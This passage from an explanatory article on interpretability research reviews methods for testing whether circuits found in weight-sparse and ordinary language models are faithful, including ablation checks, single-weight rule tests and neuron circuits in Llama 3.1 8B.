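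*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits the weights of a finished language model into simple pieces and predicts which pieces each input needs. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same when the pieces predicted to be unneeded are switched off in any combination, fully or partly. This is stricter than requiring only the right answer. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing one changes it, so both count as needed.

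The match must hold even when the other pieces stay on, because a lookup table could pass a weaker test. Somebody could invent a separate piece for every training example, each built to produce the right output for that example alone. With all other pieces off, the match would be perfect, but the pieces would not explain how the network works. Leaving the other pieces on reveals the problem, because they interfere with the output. The stricter test also allows explanations to be combined. If one set of pieces explains the first input and another set explains the second, both sets together should still give the right output for both inputs.

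A sufficiently strong optimizer can probably break any circuit, even a faithful one, by adding up tiny irrelevant effects. The reply to Drori therefore recommends making the optimizer choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, so that it cannot exploit the noise in individual inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage to their decomposition by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. They would like more robustness than this but do not aim for complete robustness, and they suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform. When comparing two circuits, it makes sense to give the optimizer the same number of steps on each.

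### A checking procedure

These results suggest six checks for a circuit from any constrained network.

| Check | What to do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense task | Run the same search on a rule the network never learned | The circuit is about as small as the real one |
| Sufficiency and necessity | Switch off everything except the circuit, then only the circuit | The circuit alone behaves differently from the network, or the network manages without it |
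| Other combinations | Switch outside nodes off in random or adversarial subsets | Some subset changes the answer |
| Several seeds | Repeat the search from different random starts | The circuits behave differently from one another |
| Unseen inputs | Use inputs on which rival explanations disagree | The circuit and the network give different answers |
| Activations | Compare every node and attention pattern in the circuit and the full network | A node responds to something else, or a pattern is missing |

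Researchers should settle on an ablation method before the first check. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation method had a large effect on circuits' scores. If zero ablation and mean ablation lead to different conclusions, the write-up should include both results.

Nobody has established how much larger the circuit for a nonsense task must be than the circuit for a real one for a method to pass this test. Drori's factor of three is a weak pass, because a 30-node circuit is still small enough to be mistaken for a discovery. Running several nonsense tasks would show how much the sizes vary by chance.

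For the second check, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two ratios. Let s be the network's preference for the right answer over a wrong one:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{s_{\text{circuit only}} - s_{\text{all off}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{all off}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{s_{\text{circuit off}} - s_{\text{all off}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{all off}}}$$

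They call these faithfulness and completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the three-neuron example, if the score is 0 with everything off, A has a faithfulness of 4/2 = 2 and a completeness of −2/2 = −1. Both are far from ideal, so the ratios reveal a problem that counting right answers misses. Averaging over inputs can still hide the problem, because a circuit with a faithfulness of 2 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest averages a perfect 1, so it is better to look at the ratios for individual inputs.

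A necessary circuit should also be specific to its task, since removing enough nodes will reduce performance on any task. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* tests this in transformers that predict the next step of simple logical proofs. Some proofs need one rule and others combine several. In a network with 75% of its weights at zero, the researchers removed the nodes that were in the circuits for combined proofs but not in the circuits for the matching single rules. Accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. The nodes therefore matter mainly for combining rules, although accuracy on at least one kind of combined proof remained high without them.

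Counting the nodes shared by circuits from different seeds requires a random baseline. In the same study, repeated searches of one network gave circuits with an overlap of 0.78–0.80, where 1 means identical. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.75–0.77, so most of the apparent agreement came from size alone. Ties can also inflate the overlap. The ten highest-ranked attention heads in a dense and a sparse network had an overlap of 0.67, but many heads had equal scores and the software had listed them in a fixed order. With random tie-breaking, the overlap dropped to 0.03. Comparing what the circuits do on new inputs avoids both problems.

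On unseen inputs, a circuit should give the same answer as the full network, even when that answer is wrong. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their networks. Two of the three did not behave like the full network on these inputs, although they matched it well on average on typical inputs. One of the two works out which person in a sentence receives something, a harder version of Drori's second task.

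Comparing activations is quick and should come before the slow work of naming nodes. If a node's role in the circuit differs from its role in the full network, its name describes only the circuit. Passing all six checks doesn't prove that an explanation is right. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Drori considers that approach promising but possibly too strict.

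### Testing one weight at a time

Another approach avoids large ablations. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove a single weight and leave the rest of the network running, so a search cannot remove a convenient set of opposing neurons. They ask whether a short rule can describe when that weight matters.

1. Set the weight to zero and record where in a body of text the predictions change.
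2. Show a language model the places that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side. It writes up to 100 candidate rules as small computer programs, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and measure the loss. Then remove it only where the rule applies, and measure again.
4. Discard rules that apply to more than half of the text, and keep the best of the rest.

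The two measurements give the recovery and the inverse:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{kept where rule applies}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{kept elsewhere}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

A weight's recovery is the fraction of the loss increase from removing it everywhere that is avoided by keeping it only where the rule applies. Its inverse is the fraction avoided by keeping it only in the other places. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, so the recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only in the other places leaves the loss 0.0008 above normal, so the inverse is 0.2.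 The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.8, so the weight passes.

A rule that picks 40% of the text at random would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, for a score of 0.4. Because no rule may cover more than half of the text, a random rule scores at most about 0.5. The "import or from" rule had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A rule linking another weight to "would" and "could" had a recovery of 0.27 and an inverse of 0.73, so it scored only 0.27.

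A rule might fit quirks of the text that the language model used to write it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored each rule again on new text, and then on ten more samples. The last column counts only weights whose average score across those ten samples was reliably high.

| Network | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
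| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to non-zero weights in the layers of neurons. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17–35% for sparse networks and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The stricter test halved or nearly halved the sparse figures and removed most of the dense ones.

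The two story networks give the fairest comparison because they learned from the same text. The sparse one had about six times the share of readable weights. The four networks ranked in the same order when four different language models wrote the rules and when the pass mark changed. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, and it doesn't depend on the search that Drori criticised.

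Even so, about 85% of the non-zero weights in the better network failed the test. Some may be readable in ways the test cannot detect. The rules use only nearby tokens, so they cannot express "this phrase refers to a person" or track something over a long passage. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could use tokens up to eight positions back. Many other weights have effects too small to distinguish from measurement noise. In the sparse networks, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

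The test can also pass a weight whose function nobody understands, because a rule describes when the weight matters but not what it contributes. Percentages differed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute figures. Removing one weight at a time also misses redundancy, since removing either of two weights that do the same job may change almost nothing.

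Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most parameters in a sparse network are readable if one counts the zeros. The zeros leave fewer weights to interpret, but the network's behaviour comes from the nonzero weights, most of which are still unexplained.

Where the test works, it can add detail that neuron descriptions lack. For example, one neuron in the sparse Python network is active mainly on numbers. Its nine incoming weights got separate rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

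### Was the constraint needed?

Arora and colleagues found small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model not trained to be readable. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is", sometimes with other nouns in between. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 were almost perfectly sufficient and necessary. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

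Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because many used the layer's output, where the outgoing weights have already mixed the neurons together. Using the activations themselves, which have a privileged basis, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

In a second experiment, the instruction-tuned version of Llama had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the group for the general idea of a state did not alter the top answer. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital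 to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

These circuits pass some of the six checks but not all. The 40 new sentence pairs follow the same templates as the original 300, so they cannot expose a circuit that fails on other kinds of input. The reply that proposed adversarial ablation also included an unconfirmed suspicion that recent work on neurons has the same cancellation problem. However, Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by estimated effect instead of searching directly for the set with the lowest loss. Drori expects ranking methods to produce fewer false circuits, but nobody has tested this.

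The larger difference is in the connections. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the verb preference, and they acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily. A person can read the nine edges of the string-closing circuit in the weight-sparse transformer but not 100,000, although the tasks and models are too different for an exact comparison. An ordinary network may therefore be good enough for finding which neurons matter, while a constraint on the weights helps in following how they interact.

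An older experiment suggests that removing weights does not by itself make neurons more readable. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights from an image network, ResNet-50, and retrained it from an early point in training each time. They counted a neuron as readable if the image regions that activated it overlapped sufficiently with regions people had labelled as a concept, such as a texture or an object. Sparsity neither exposed a simpler network underneath nor forced concepts to share neurons. The number of readable neurons, out of 2,048, stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left. Below that, it fell together with accuracy.

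The network could have learned more readable neurons during retraining, but it did not. Removing weights that a network can easily spare seems to leave its neurons much as they were. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally readable neurons were still readable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept. The limit in Gao and colleagues' sparsest transformers is far tighter and may force the network into a different organisation. Frankle and Bau also measured only neurons, so pruning may still have made the circuits smaller, since a pruned neuron that still detects the same texture has fewer connections to trace.
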